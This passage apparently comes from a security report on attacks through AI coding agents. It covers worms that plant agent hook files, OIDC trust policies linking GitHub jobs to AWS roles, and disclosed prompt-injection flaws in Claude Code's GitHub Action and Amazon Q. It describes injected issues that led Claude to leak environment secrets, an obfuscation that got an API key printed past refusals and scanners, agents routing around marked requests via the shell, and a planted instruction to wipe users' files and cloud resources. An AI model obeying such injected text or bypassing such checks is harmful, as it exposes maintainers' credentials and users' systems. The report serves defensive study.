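Wiz lists similar flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, and two from 2020 and 2021 in VS Code and an npm extension for it. So editors were running commands from project files before coding agents became common. Agents have added more project files that can run commands, and developers often use agents while logged in to cloud services.

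### Worms that plant startup files in repositories

During 2026 attackers began to use such files on a large scale, mostly through documented features of the tools. Claude Code lets a project define hooks, commands that run at set moments such as the start of a session. VS Code can run tasks when someone opens a folder. Teams can use both to set up a project.

OpenSourceMalware reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, copied the VS Code technique from older malware and added a Claude Code hook. In June a related worm called Hades did the same for more tools. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes how Hades used one stolen GitHub token to commit settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository the victim could write to. Some of these settings started the malware without a prompt. The worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories,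 but that number does not measure how many people opened an infected copy.

Here the agent's configuration widened the attackers' reach. With a stolen GitHub token alone, they could change code but had no access to other developers' laptops. They gained that access when a colleague downloaded the repository and started an agent, and they could then use the colleague's tokens to get into more repositories.

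The Nx attackers had used packages' installation scripts, which a new version of npm stopped running by default from 8 July 2026, according to Yassin and Rapoport's *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (2026). But a worm found that month in packages from the AsyncAPI project ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking installation scripts did not stop it. It also rewrote the settings of four coding tools, according to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026), which relays an analysis by the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security.

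The largest of these campaigns, ChainDrop, began on 4 August with keyv, a storage library downloaded more than 600 million times the month before. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that the worm combined an installation script with hooks for Claude Code and VS Code. If it stole a GitHub App's token, it could add the hooks to up to 50 branches of each repository. It committed under the name "claude", so a team that uses Claude Code might easily overlook the commits.

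Estimates of ChainDrop's size vary widely. Elastic and Microsoft both count more than 400 packages. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that one security company had verified 353 malicious versions of 79 packages, while another had counted at least 868 packages. The hooks offered a second route of infection besides installation, but Elastic and Microsoft do not separate developers infected by each route, and nobody has published a figure for how much of the damage came through the hooks.

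The startup files also make the worm harder to remove, because they stay in the repository after the malicious package is uninstalled, sometimes on branches that nobody has opened for months. Yassin and Rapoport advise teams to search every branch and to require review for changes to these files, as they would for production code. Revoking stolen tokens also needs care. Microsoft found that ChainDrop can install a monitor that runs destructive code when someone revokes the token it watches. Microsoft recommends replacing credentials from a clean machine and rebuilding infected machines.

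## How a pipeline's identity becomes a cloud role

Starting with a GitHub token stolen through Nx, an intruder gained full control of a company's AWS account within three days. The intruder got from GitHub into AWS through a trust relationship that companies set up so their pipelines can work without stored cloud keys. A coding agent in a pipeline can use the same kind of relationship if its job is allowed to request an identity token and a cloud role accepts that token.

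### The exchange between GitHub and AWS

A workflow that deploys software has to prove its identity to the cloud provider. A team can store a long-lived cloud key as a repository secret, but anyone who copies the key can then use it until somebody revokes it. An OIDC token, named after the OpenID Connect standard, avoids the need for a stored key. With AWS, the exchange works like this:

1. A maintainer gives the job the permission `id-token: write` in the workflow file.
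2. A step in the job asks GitHub for a token. GitHub signs one containing facts about the run, called claims. They include the repository, the branch, the event that started the workflow and, if the job names one, the environment. An environment is a deployment target, such as production, to which maintainers can attach rules.
3. The step sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants. It needs no AWS credentials to make this request.
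4. AWS verifies the token and compares its claims with the role's trust policy.
5. If they match, AWS returns temporary keys for the role.

The keys last one hour by default, according to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the reference page for the request in step 3. The caller can ask for any duration from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which can be at most 12 hours.

GitHub explains in its guide to the AWS setup that `id-token: write` only lets a job request a token and use it with other services. Despite its name, the permission does not let the job modify anything. A reviewer who sees that an agent's job has read-only access to the code may therefore overlook that the job can also obtain production credentials. The permission applies to the whole job, so a shell command run by the agent can request a token as easily as the intended step can.

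AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* distinguishes the two policies that every AWS role has. The trust policy determines who may assume the role, and the permissions policy determines what the role may do. How much a mistake in one matters depends on the other. A trust policy that admits too many jobs does little harm if the role can only read a public file, but if the role has administrator rights, even a strict trust policy gives the one job it admits control of the whole account.

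### Two trust policies for one repository

Trust policies for GitHub usually test the subject claim, a string that GitHub builds from facts about the job. It starts with the repository. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the environment comes next if the job names one. Otherwise, the subject contains "pull_request" if a pull request event started the workflow, or the branch or tag if another event did.

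Suppose a company called bikeshop created a repository called store in August 2026. One job runs an agent that reads new issues and labels them. Another job deploys the shop to an environment called production. GitHub runs issue workflows from the repository's default branch, here main, so the two jobs have these subjects:

- issue triage: `repo:bikeshop@1201/store@3407:ref:refs/heads/main`
- deployment: `repo:bikeshop@1201/store@3407:environment:production`

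The company has one deployment role in AWS. The table shows which jobs can assume it under each of two trust policies, if both jobs have `id-token: write`.

| Subject that the trust policy accepts | Triage job | Deployment job |
|---|---|---|
| `repo:bikeshop@1201/store@3407:*` (any workflow in the repository) | Gets the role | Gets the role |
| `repo:bikeshop@1201/store@3407:environment:production` | AWS refuses | Gets the role |

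Under the wildcard policy, a stranger who opens an issue can influence a process that is able to deploy the shop. The maintainers may never have intended this, since the triage workflow need not mention AWS at all. Restricting the role to the main branch would make things worse. AWS would still accept the triage job, which runs on main, but would refuse the deployment job because its subject names the environment and not the branch.

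AWS rejects a new or updated trust policy for GitHub if the policy has no condition on the subject, or only a bare wildcard, because any repository on GitHub could then assume the role. But it accepts a wildcard after the repository's name, and GitHub's guide includes such a policy as an example. AWS's console requires an administrator to enter the GitHub organisation, but not the repository or branch. If the administrator leaves those two blank, the role accepts every workflow in every repository of the organisation.

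The numbers in the example are permanent IDs for the owner and the repository, which GitHub (2026) added to deal with recycled names. Under the older format, the subject contained only names. If a company gave up its GitHub name, whoever registered it next could create a repository with the old name and obtain tokens that matched the company's trust policies. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use the new format automatically. Owners of other repositories have to opt in. A trust policy written for the old format will not match the new one, so owners who opt in also have to update their policies, and renaming an old repository can stop its deployments.

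### How much an environment condition protects

GitHub fills in the token's claims from the run itself, so text in an issue can't alter them. Even if an injected instruction leads the agent to request the deployment role, GitHub won't sign a token that names the production environment for a job outside it.

However, someone who can edit the workflow could add the environment's name to the triage job, and the subject would then match. GitHub and AWS both recommend protection rules for this reason. A rule can limit which branches may deploy to an environment, but that alone would not exclude a triage job on main. A team can also require a person to approve each job before it enters the environment, which is stronger but makes deployments wait for someone available and willing to review the changes.

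Until this year, an AWS trust policy could not easily require both a particular branch and a particular environment, because the environment replaces the branch in GitHub's default subject. In February AWS (2026) announced that trust policies could test selected GitHub claims separately. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, lists these claims, which include the branch, the environment, the repository's permanent ID and the workflow. GitHub's guide still has a note that AWS does not support custom claims, but AWS's announcement has made that note out of date. A trust policy still needs a condition on the subject, since AWS returned an error when Akaike tried to create a role without one.

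A role condition that checks the `workflow` claim is weak, because the claim contains only a name, which anyone who can add a workflow file can copy. A condition on `job_workflow_ref` is stronger, because that claim contains the location and branch of a reusable workflow, a shared file that other workflows call. A company can keep its deployment workflow in a repository that few people can change, and let the role accept only jobs that use that workflow. The company then has to move its deployments into the shared workflow, and anyone who wants to change how they deploy depends on the few people who maintain it.

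None of these conditions checks where the code that the approved job runs came from. If an agent's change to a build script reaches the main branch, the deployment job will run that script with the production role, and every claim in the job's token will be accurate.

### From a stolen GitHub token to an AWS administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the intrusion that began with Nx. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled it in 2025. Google tracks the intruder as UNC6426 and keeps the victim's name confidential.

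The malware reached an employee's computer through the Nx editor extension and stole a GitHub token. Google attributes the token's first use, later that day, to the unidentified group behind the Nx attack, and the rest of the intrusion to UNC6426.

Two days after the infection, UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub environment with a tool that extracts secrets by planting malicious pipelines. The tool exposed the credentials of a GitHub service account, which is meant for programs. A day later, UNC6426 used that account and the same tool in the OIDC exchange to get temporary keys for a role in the company's production environment.

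The role was called Github-Actions-CloudFormation. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates servers, databases and other resources from a template. It can also create roles, and this pipeline had permission to do so. UNC6426 submitted a template whose only purpose was to create a new role with AWS's ready-made administrator policy.

With administrator rights, UNC6426 copied files from the company's cloud storage, terminated production servers and databases, decrypted application keys, and made all of the company's internal repositories public. It had already done all this when the company, which detected the activity three days after the infection, quickly removed its access.

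Google Cloud blames excessive permissions and does not describe the role's trust policy. A condition in that policy requiring a protected environment might have stopped the planted pipeline, unless the stolen service account could change the environment's rules. A GitHub token limited to a few repositories might have kept UNC6426 from finding the service account.

A coding agent had only a small part in this. As in other Nx infections, the malware used an AI tool on the employee's computer to look for files, but nothing in Google Cloud's account suggests that an agent took part in the exchange with AWS. UNC6426 needed two stolen credentials and most of three days before it could run a job that obtained the role. An agent in a job with `id-token: write` starts with that ability, and so does anyone who can influence the agent through an issue.

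### Why permission to create roles has no upper limit

A list of the operations a role permits can greatly understate what its holder can do. Suppose the pipeline role permits creating a role, attaching any policy to it, and choosing who may assume it. The holder can then create and assume a role that permits any operation that anyone in the account could be allowed to perform. The agent's reach, defined earlier as R, is then the full set of those operations, however few the pipeline role permits directly.

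AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* illustrates this with an administrator who lets an employee create user accounts but gives him no access to the company's storage. According to the documentation, the administrator is in effect trusting the employee with the storage too, because the employee can create a user who has access to it.

CloudFormation requires its caller to acknowledge that a template may create roles, and UNC6426 supplied that acknowledgement with the template. The requirement can prevent an accident, but the program making the request can also confirm it, which is the weakness Crane complained about after the PocketOS deletion.

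The simplest remedy is to remove the pipeline's permission to create roles or attach policies to them. Google Cloud recommends this, and adds that a pipeline that only updates existing infrastructure should not have permission to create new CloudFormation stacks, the groups of resources that templates define. Restricting stacks would not be enough without also removing the permission to create roles, because an update to an existing stack can add a role. Removing this permission is inconvenient for teams whose applications regularly need new roles, because someone else must create them or approve temporary permission each time.

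A permission boundary, a policy that limits what a role can do but grants nothing itself, offers a compromise. An administrator can let the pipeline create roles only if it attaches a particular boundary, B, to each one. The pipeline can then do no more than P together with B, even if it gives a new role a policy that grants administrator rights. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* uses this approach for a CloudFormation role that can create roles for applications but cannot use them to escalate its own privileges.

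For this to work, the pipeline must not be able to edit the boundary, remove it from a role, or give new policies to existing roles that lack it. A boundary on the pipeline's own role is not enough if it still allows the pipeline to create unrestricted roles. A policy attached to a resource, such as a stored secret, can also grant access directly to a role's session, in which case the boundary blocks the access only if it explicitly denies that access. Maintaining these controls takes expertise, and a boundary that is too narrow will block legitimate deployments when an application starts using a new service.

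### Keeping an agent's job away from the deployment role

For an agent that only reads and labels issues, it is best to leave out `id-token: write`. Without an identity token, the job cannot assume any cloud role through this exchange, even if a role's trust policy is too loose. Maintainers can set the permission for a single job or a whole workflow, so they should give it only to the deployment job. Leaving it out elsewhere usually has no drawback, but some agents need the identity token for another purpose. Claude Code's GitHub Action, for instance, can exchange it for a GitHub App token, so a team that removes the permission has to supply a repository credential another way.

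An agent that investigates failed deployments may need cloud access. It should have its own role, with permission to read the relevant logs and little else, and a trust policy that accepts only its pipeline job. This gives teams more roles to maintain. In a post on agent access, AWS warns that developers tend to add permissions as agents gain tools without removing old permissions, and recommends reviewing agent roles every quarter. It also recommends basing permissions on how much damage would be acceptable if the agent used all of them, as well as on what the agent is supposed to do.

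AWS also offers session policies, which narrow a role's permissions for one set of temporary keys. The keys permit only operations that both the role and the session policy allow, so a job could assume a broad role and receive keys that only allow reading data. AWS suggests that developers who build their own agents request new keys for each tool, with a session policy that allows only what the tool needs.

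In a GitHub job, a session policy has a serious weakness because the caller chooses whether to send it. A setup step may use one to obtain read-only keys for the agent, but if the job still has `id-token: write`, the agent can request another identity token and repeat the exchange without the policy, which gives it the full role. A session policy is therefore a reliable limit only if something outside the agent's job makes the exchange and passes on the narrowed keys. A separate role with fewer permissions is simpler and achieves much the same result if the agent's needs do not vary much between tasks.

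Short-lived keys help if somebody copies them from a log and tries them a day later. They do much less against an agent or an intruder who uses them at once. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, while keys from this exchange last at least 15 minutes on AWS. The holder can also use the keys to create longer-lasting access, as UNC6426 did with its administrator role. In another intrusion described by Google Cloud, a group tracked as UNC4899 stole a token for a pipeline's service account and installed a backdoor to get around the token's expiry. It later stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency. Shorter lifetimes are still worthwhile, though they can interrupt deployments that take longer than expected.

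### Marking the requests that agents make

A role's permissions normally apply equally to a person and to an agent using that person's credentials. In 2026 AWS described a way to treat them differently. When a request passes through an MCP server that AWS operates, AWS adds a mark called `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and another that identifies the server. Administrators can write policies that check for these marks. An example policy from AWS allows an agent to read files from storage but denies delete requests that carry the mark. The developer can still delete files directly with the same role.

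AWS adds the marks inside its own service, so the agent cannot forge or remove them on requests that pass through it. But most coding agents also have a shell. If the agent runs AWS's command-line tool there, its request goes straight to the cloud without a mark, and AWS treats it like a request from the developer. AWS acknowledges this in its post on agent access and advises customers to rely on narrow roles for such requests, or to remove the shell from agents that do not need it.

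The gap matters because an agent that fails one way often tries another. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential mismatch by looking for a different credential. An agent that gets an error deleting a file through the MCP server might run the equivalent shell command, even with no attacker involved and no intent to evade a rule.

On a role that only agents use, an administrator could reverse the rule and allow operations only when the mark is present. Unmarked requests from the shell would then fail, so the agent would have to do all its cloud work through AWS's MCP servers. Existing deployment scripts that call AWS directly would also stop working under that role. Companies that run their own MCP servers can tag agent sessions instead, but the tags can be trusted only if the server's code adds them correctly.

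## How one public issue could lead to write access through Claude Code's GitHub Action

Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code, which runs the agent inside a repository's workflows, exchanges an identity token for write access to the repository, rather than for cloud access. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed how an outsider could gain that write access by opening a public issue. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaws to Anthropic in January 2026 and published them on 1 June, after Anthropic had fixed them.

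### What the default workflow file declares and what the job can obtain

A team can add the action by installing Anthropic's Claude GitHub App on a repository and copying in a ready-made workflow file. Developers can then write "@claude" in an issue or comment to ask for a change. The workflow file gives the job five permissions, four of them read-only.

| Line in the file | What the job's GITHUB_TOKEN may do | What the job may do with the Claude App's token |
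|---|---|---|
| `contents: read` | Read the code | Read and change the code |
| `pull-requests: read` | Read pull requests | Read, create and update pull requests |
| `issues: read` | Read issues | Read and edit issues |
| `actions: read` | Read the results of workflow runs | The same |
| `id-token: write` | Nothing more in the repository | Obtain the App's token in the first place |
| No line | Nothing | Change workflow files and take part in discussions |

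The fifth permission, `id-token: write`, makes the last column possible. The action sends its identity token to Anthropic's server, which returns an installation token for the Claude App, much as AWS returns keys for a role. Anthropic confirms in its documentation that the action needs this permission for its default login method. The four read-only permissions limit GITHUB_TOKEN but not the App's token.

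Let D be the set of operations that the declared lines allow, and A the set that the App's token allows. With `id-token: write`, the job's reach within the repository is

R = D ∪ A.

In the default file, A already contains everything in D, so tightening the read-only lines would leave R unchanged. Removing `id-token: write` would reduce R to D.

Claude's GitHub App has more permissions than the action uses because every Claude feature that works with GitHub shares the same App. A GitHub App has one set of permissions, which a repository's owner must accept in full. *Security*, the action's security documentation, lists three permissions that the action uses: write access to contents, issues and pull requests. It lists four others, including write access to workflows, as requested for future features. Anyone who installs the App only for the action therefore also grants those four unused permissions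 at installation.

Anthropic also makes the App's token short-lived and limits it to the repository where the job runs. By default, Claude puts its changes on a new branch and leaves the user to open the pull request, but this default doesn't restrict the token itself. Somebody who copies the token can push to any branch that the repository's rules leave open.

The file's `if:` condition checks whether a comment or issue mentions @claude, but not who wrote it. A stranger's comment can therefore start the runner, and the action itself must then reject the request. The `uses:` line identifies the action by the tag `v1`, which Anthropic moves to newer code from time to time. The job runs whatever code the tag points to at the time, with all the rights in the table.

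### From a stranger's issue to the App's token

The action normally accepts requests only from people with write access to the repository. In January, its check made an exception for GitHub Apps by passing any account whose name ended in "[bot]". The exception was based on the assumption that an administrator had installed the App. But anyone can register a GitHub App, install it on their own repository, and use its token to open an issue in any public repository, without being given permission there.

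This exception did not directly expose the default file, which runs the action in interactive mode. That mode waits for a mention of @claude, and it also checked that the account belonged to a person. Automation mode, where the agent follows a prompt the maintainers wrote in advance, had no such check. Yet a November 2025 edition of *Security* already stated that Apps and bots could not trigger the action by default, so maintainers who relied on it would have been wrong about every workflow in automation mode.

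Anthropic itself used automation mode to sort new issues in Claude Code's public repository. The workflow instructed Claude to fetch each issue and gave it a tool for editing issues. RyotaK wrote an issue that Claude mistook for an error message. Trying to recover, Claude followed the instructions in the issue, read the environment variables of its process and copied them into the public issue. Claude Code did not ask for approval, because it treats some shell commands that only read files as harmless.

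The variables included the two values a job uses to request its identity token. Anyone who had them could repeat the exchange from another machine and receive the App's installation token. The identity token would be genuine and would correctly describe the repository and workflow, but it doesn't identify who is holding it. Much like the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example, Anthropic's server could therefore be made to use its authority for someone who wasn't entitled to it.

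Each permission in this chain had a sensible reason. Maintainers of a public project want bug reports from strangers, and an agent that sorts issues has to read and edit them. A job that changes code needs a credential, and a short-lived one is better than a stored key. The harm came from the exception for Apps, which let a stranger's text into a job that could obtain far more access than sorting issues required.

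A similar workflow ran in the repository that holds the action's own code. An attacker with write access there could have altered the action and so reached the repositories that use it. RyotaK writes that this would have compromised all of them, which is slightly too strong, because a repository that had pinned its workflow to a specific version would have kept running the old code until someone updated it. Repositories that follow the `v1` tag would have run the altered code once the attacker moved the tag.

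The Hacker News reported that RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories. It found no public sign that anyone had used the attack against Anthropic's action.

### How an issue-sorting example opened a second route

RyotaK's other finding, which did not depend on the exception for Apps, concerned an example workflow that Anthropic had published for labelling new issues. The workflow contained a setting that let any GitHub user trigger the agent. According to a comment in the file, the setting was necessary if people without write access create issues, as is normal in an open-source project. The workflow gave Claude the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN, rather than the Claude App's token, with permission to read the code and write to issues.

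Anthropic's documentation already described the setting as a significant risk, suitable only for jobs with very limited permissions, and gave issue labelling as an example. RyotaK disputed that issue labelling was a suitable job. The job holds an Anthropic API key, which is itself worth stealing. The action also published a summary of Claude's work on each run's public page, so an injected instruction could expose a secret there. The `issues: write` permission also allows editing issues that other people wrote.

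That last right matters much more if the same repository also has the default workflow. Suppose an attacker opens an issue and gets Claude to reveal the labelling job's token in its summary. A maintainer then opens another issue and asks @claude to fix something. The attacker uses the stolen token to change the text of the maintainer's issue before the agent fetches it. The action's check passes because the maintainer started the run, and the agent treats the attacker's text as the maintainer's request. This second job has `id-token: write`, so the attacker can then obtain the App's token as before.

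Reviewing the two workflows separately would probably not reveal this path from a public issue to write access. Strangers can trigger the labelling job, but it can't change the code. The default job can obtain a token that allows code changes, but it only takes requests from trusted people. However, when an agent takes its instructions from issues, any person or job that can edit those issues can also instruct the agent.

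The combined attack is harder than the first one. GITHUB_TOKEN stops working when its job ends, so the attacker would have little time to use it. The edit must also arrive after the maintainer's request and before the agent first reads the issue. RyotaK does not estimate how often both would succeed, but an attacker can try repeatedly because opening an issue is free.

Many repositories had copied the example. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. This was a month after RyotaK reported the problem and more than three months before publication. Later that month, according to The Hacker News, an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw tried to influence a Claude-based code reviewer through a configuration file, but Claude refused.

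### What each fix took away

Anthropic closed the exception for Apps on 16 January, four days after the report. RyotaK reported the misconfigured example the next day, and several rounds of fixes and new bypasses followed between February and April. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale, and paid RyotaK a total of $4,800.

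| Change | What it removed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Automation mode rejects bots by default | The untrusted caller | A setting that admits bots again |
| The action no longer publishes run summaries by default | A public output channel | Other tools that can post or send data |
| A wrapper restricts GitHub's command-line tool to expected arguments | Another output channel | Any unrestricted command that can contact other servers |
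| Claude Code removes secrets from the environment of the programs it starts | The credential, as those programs see it | The credential in Claude Code's own process |
| The action ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger | Late edits by an attacker | Dependence on knowing the correct trigger time |

The wrapper in the third row shows how hard it is to close every output channel. The seemingly safe command for viewing an issue accepted a full web address as well as an issue number, so an injected instruction could make Claude put a secret in that address. The wrapper now accepts only an issue number. Other commands may have similar uses that nobody has thought of yet.

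The five changes made the App's token harder for an outsider to reach, but none of them reduced what the token can do or stopped a job with `id-token: write` from obtaining it. The first change is particularly valuable because it protects teams that never adjust their settings, though a maintainer can undo it by allowing all bots with a wildcard. *Security* warns that the action does not check whether an allowed bot has any rights in the repository, so using the wildcard on a public repository roughly restores the situation of early January.

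RyotaK advises against letting users without write access trigger the action at all, even in a job with few permissions, and has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Following this advice would end the automatic sorting of strangers' issues that the example was meant to provide. A project that finds the sorting useful can reasonably keep it if the job holds nothing whose loss would seriously harm the project, but it should expect that somebody will eventually get past the agent's restrictions.

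Checking the caller also fails when a trusted person directs the agent to untrusted material. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) describes an earlier flaw of this kind. When a maintainer asked Claude to look at a pull request, the action could download the contributor's branch and start the MCP servers listed in a configuration file on that branch. The contributor's commands then ran on the runner without any prompt injection and could read the workflow's secrets. The Amazon Q extension had the same weakness on developers' laptops.

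Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 1.0.74. Repositories that follow the `v1` tag received the fix automatically, while maintainers of repositories pinned to an older version had to update them manually. Following a moving tag brings security fixes quickly, but it requires trusting whoever can change the action's repository.

### The API key in Claude Code's own process

Claude Code still held secrets that had been removed from the programs Claude starts. Microsoft reported on 29 April that an outsider could reach them through a different tool.

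Claude Code starts a separate process for each shell command Claude runs. In workflows open to users without write access, it removed secrets from that process's environment and could also isolate the process in a sandbox. But Claude's file-reading tool ran inside Claude Code's own process, whose environment still contained the Anthropic API key. Linux exposes a process's environment as a readable file, and Microsoft's researchers used an injected request to get Claude to open that file.

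The request also included an instruction to alter the key before printing it, in a way the attacker could easily reverse. Because of this change, Claude printed the key, though it usually refuses to reveal credentials, and GitHub's scanner, which hides text that looks like a known type of key, did not catch it.

Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the file-reading tool from opening a number of sensitive system files. The API key stays in the process because Claude Code needs it to call the model. Microsoft demonstrated only that this key could be stolen, but wrote that other credentials on the runner might be exposed too. In a job with `id-token: write`, these could include the two values RyotaK had found in the environment.

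eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers later research, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, in which a single malicious issue could again lead to command execution and stolen credentials. Anthropic released several patches and assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-54316. Updating to 1.0.94, which The Hacker News recommended in June as the minimum, is therefore no longer enough.

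### Influencing an approved run without stealing its token

If a maintainer has approved a run that can push code, an attacker may be able to get write access by changing what the agent reads during that run, without taking a credential off the runner.

The action's protection against late edits is meant to prevent this. It leaves out comments written or changed after the triggering event. Anthropic made a simpler change for issue titles, recorded in the repository of *Claude Code Action*. The action used to fetch the title from GitHub after the run had started, so it could pick up a later edit. It now uses the title that GitHub sent with the event, which nobody can alter afterwards.

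Comments do not have this protection, because the action still fetches them during the run and relies on the cutoff time to filter them. *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, by Jha of the security company CodeAnt, describes how that time could be wrong. CodeAnt examined version 1.0.185, long after RyotaK's fixes.

The flaw affects workflows that start when a maintainer puts a particular label on an issue. The action checked the permissions of the person named in the original event, but it took the cutoff time for comments from the newest event with the same label in the issue's history, whoever had caused it. GitHub's triage role lets people manage labels and comment on issues without letting them write code. Someone with that role could not have started the run, because they would have failed the permission check, but they could create a newer label event. This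 moved the cutoff forward and admitted a comment that the action should have excluded.

CodeAnt tested this in two parts. The first ran the action's real permission-checking and prompt-building code with simulated GitHub responses. The excluded comment entered the prompt only when the later event had the same label. In the second, a maintainer's task for Claude was to copy a release approval from the discussion into a file and push it. The action's bundled software copied and pushed the attacker's value in all three runs, and pushed nothing in the matching runs without the later event.

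The second test used a local stand-in for the model, so it shows which data and rights the software supplies but not how often a live Claude would accept the value. There was little for a model to reject, because the comment contained no instruction, only a false approval value of the kind the maintainer had asked for. Better resistance to prompt injection, which Willison's August discussion described in newer Claude models, would therefore probably not help. Keeping the token out of the agent's environment would not help either, because the action used the token for the push it was supposed to make.

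Exploiting the flaw requires a workflow that starts on a label, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing, and a task that depends on the added comment. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 and, as of 24 August, had not confirmed a fixed version. CodeAnt advises teams to restrict who can apply the triggering label and to have someone review the output of these runs before another workflow acts on it. To fix the flaw, it proposes taking the cutoff from the event that the permission check approved, as the action already does for titles.

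### Reducing what the job can obtain

Maintainers can make A smaller themselves, for example by giving the action the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and removing `id-token: write`. The permissions in the workflow file then set what the agent can do in the repository, so a labelling job that needs only `issues: write` gets only that. Anthropic requires teams to supply a token this way if they admit users without write access. *Security* advises against using a personal access token for this purpose. A personal token stays the same from run to run, so an attacker could recover it piece by piece over several runs, whereas each job receives a new GITHUB_TOKEN.

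Using GITHUB_TOKEN is less convenient for an agent that writes code, because GitHub does not start workflows for commits made with it, so tests would not run automatically on Claude's changes. To run them automatically, a team can create its own GitHub App with write access to contents, issues and pull requests. The agent can still change code, but its token can no longer change workflow files. The team has to protect the App's private key, and it still needs the official App if it uses Anthropic's code review service or automatic fixes for pull requests.

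Anthropic lets teams avoid storing a long-lived API key by exchanging the workflow's identity token for access to the model. This requires `id-token: write`, even when the team supplies its own repository token. If the official Claude App is still installed on the repository, the job could presumably use the same permission to request the App's token. A team that makes this change may therefore restore the write access it had just removed. Uninstalling the App from that repository would prevent this. A team that needs the App there can keep a stored API key for the labelling job and use a separate key for each workflow, as Microsoft recommends, so that it can revoke a stolen key without stopping the other workflows.

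## Coding tools altered through the credentials of their own build pipelines

A build turns source code into something people can install, and it usually has to run some of that code, so whoever wrote the code controls a process on the build machine. AWS (2025) warns in a bulletin on CodeBuild, its service for automatic builds and tests, that contributors' code can reach anything the build environment can. If the service builds every pull request automatically, an outsider without write access can use the build's credentials by opening one, even if the maintainers later reject it.

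Let C be the set of operations that contributors may perform directly, and B the set that the build's credentials allow. If the build processes their content without prior approval, their reach is

R = C ∪ B.

For a stranger to a public repository, C is little more than reading the code and opening issues and pull requests, so the damage depends almost entirely on B. An issue can be as effective for an attack as a pull request if the pipeline passes it to an agent that has a shell. An attacker used a pull request against Amazon in 2025, and probably an issue against Cline in 2026. Both companies make coding agents, so the altered releases went to developers' machines.

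### How a stranger's commit got into Amazon Q

The source code of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code is in a public GitHub repository, and the project used AWS CodeBuild. CodeBuild needs a repository credential to fetch the code and set up automatic builds, but this project's credential could also change the code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls it an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". An attacker extracted the token from a build's memory and used it to commit malicious code, which the project automatically included in a release. AWS lists the incident as CVE-2025-8217.

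Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the dates from public GitHub records. The attacker made the commits on Sunday, 13 July 2025. One put the malicious instructions in a file outside the main branch, and another changed the packaging script to add that file only to production releases, so tests ran without it. Amazon released the compromised version, 1.84.0, on 17 July and replaced it with a clean version, 1.85.0, about 31 hours later. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, the same day 404 Media broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

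Parts of the intrusion remain unclear. AWS says the stolen token served the repositories of its toolkit for VS Code and its software library for .NET. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, asked in The Stack when the attacker took the token, what it permitted and how long the repositories had been vulnerable. The hacker claimed to have obtained administrator credentials through a pull request in late June. Zenity Labs found no activity in the repository that month by the account that made the malicious commits, but the hacker could have used another account.

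### From the vendor's repository to users' shells

An editor extension runs with its user's rights, so the release gave the attacker access to users' laptops that the stolen token did not. The added code was meant to start Amazon Q on the user's machine with every tool approved in advance, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter by the AWS specialist Corey Quinn, the instructions were to find AWS profiles on the machine and use them to terminate servers, empty storage and delete user accounts. Write access to one repository therefore let the attacker target the shell and cloud credentials of everyone who installed the release.

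AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from executing or changing any customer's environment. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, which describes a related flaw, says the code executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both could be accurate if the extension ran the added code and the error stopped it before the agent could act, but AWS's bulletin doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

Quinn objected that AWS could not know that customers were unharmed, since the agent would have logged its deletions only on the customers' own machines. This objection is weaker if the error was in the code itself, because every copy of version 1.84.0 would have failed the same way. The error was probably deliberate, according to The Stack. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". Because the code failed, nobody learned whether the model would have refused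 the instructions.

### A similar token in another AWS repository

AWS revoked the token and made it harder for a CodeBuild job to read credentials from memory. It also advised customers to stop building strangers' pull requests automatically and to remove write permissions unless absolutely necessary. The incident prompted researchers at Wiz to examine AWS's other projects, and in August 2025 they took control of the repository for AWS's JavaScript SDK, a library that programs use to call AWS services. AWS disclosed the takeover on 15 January 2026 in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild*.

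The SDK and three other repositories allowed automatic builds only for pull requests from approved GitHub accounts, identified by number. But the filters accepted any account number that contained an approved one. GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence, so newer numbers are longer and regularly contain older ones. Wiz estimates that a new account number containing any given six-digit number comes up about every five days. Its researchers obtained a matching account and submitted a pull request, which CodeBuild built. Code in the pull request then took the repository token from a process that AWS's new memory protection did not cover.

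The token belonged to an automation account with administrator rights over the SDK's repository and several related repositories, three of them private. The researchers used it to make their own account an administrator of the SDK's repository, which allowed them to push code to the main branch and read the repository's secrets. They stopped there and reported what they had found. According to Wiz, 66% of cloud environments contain the SDK, and the AWS web console uses it.

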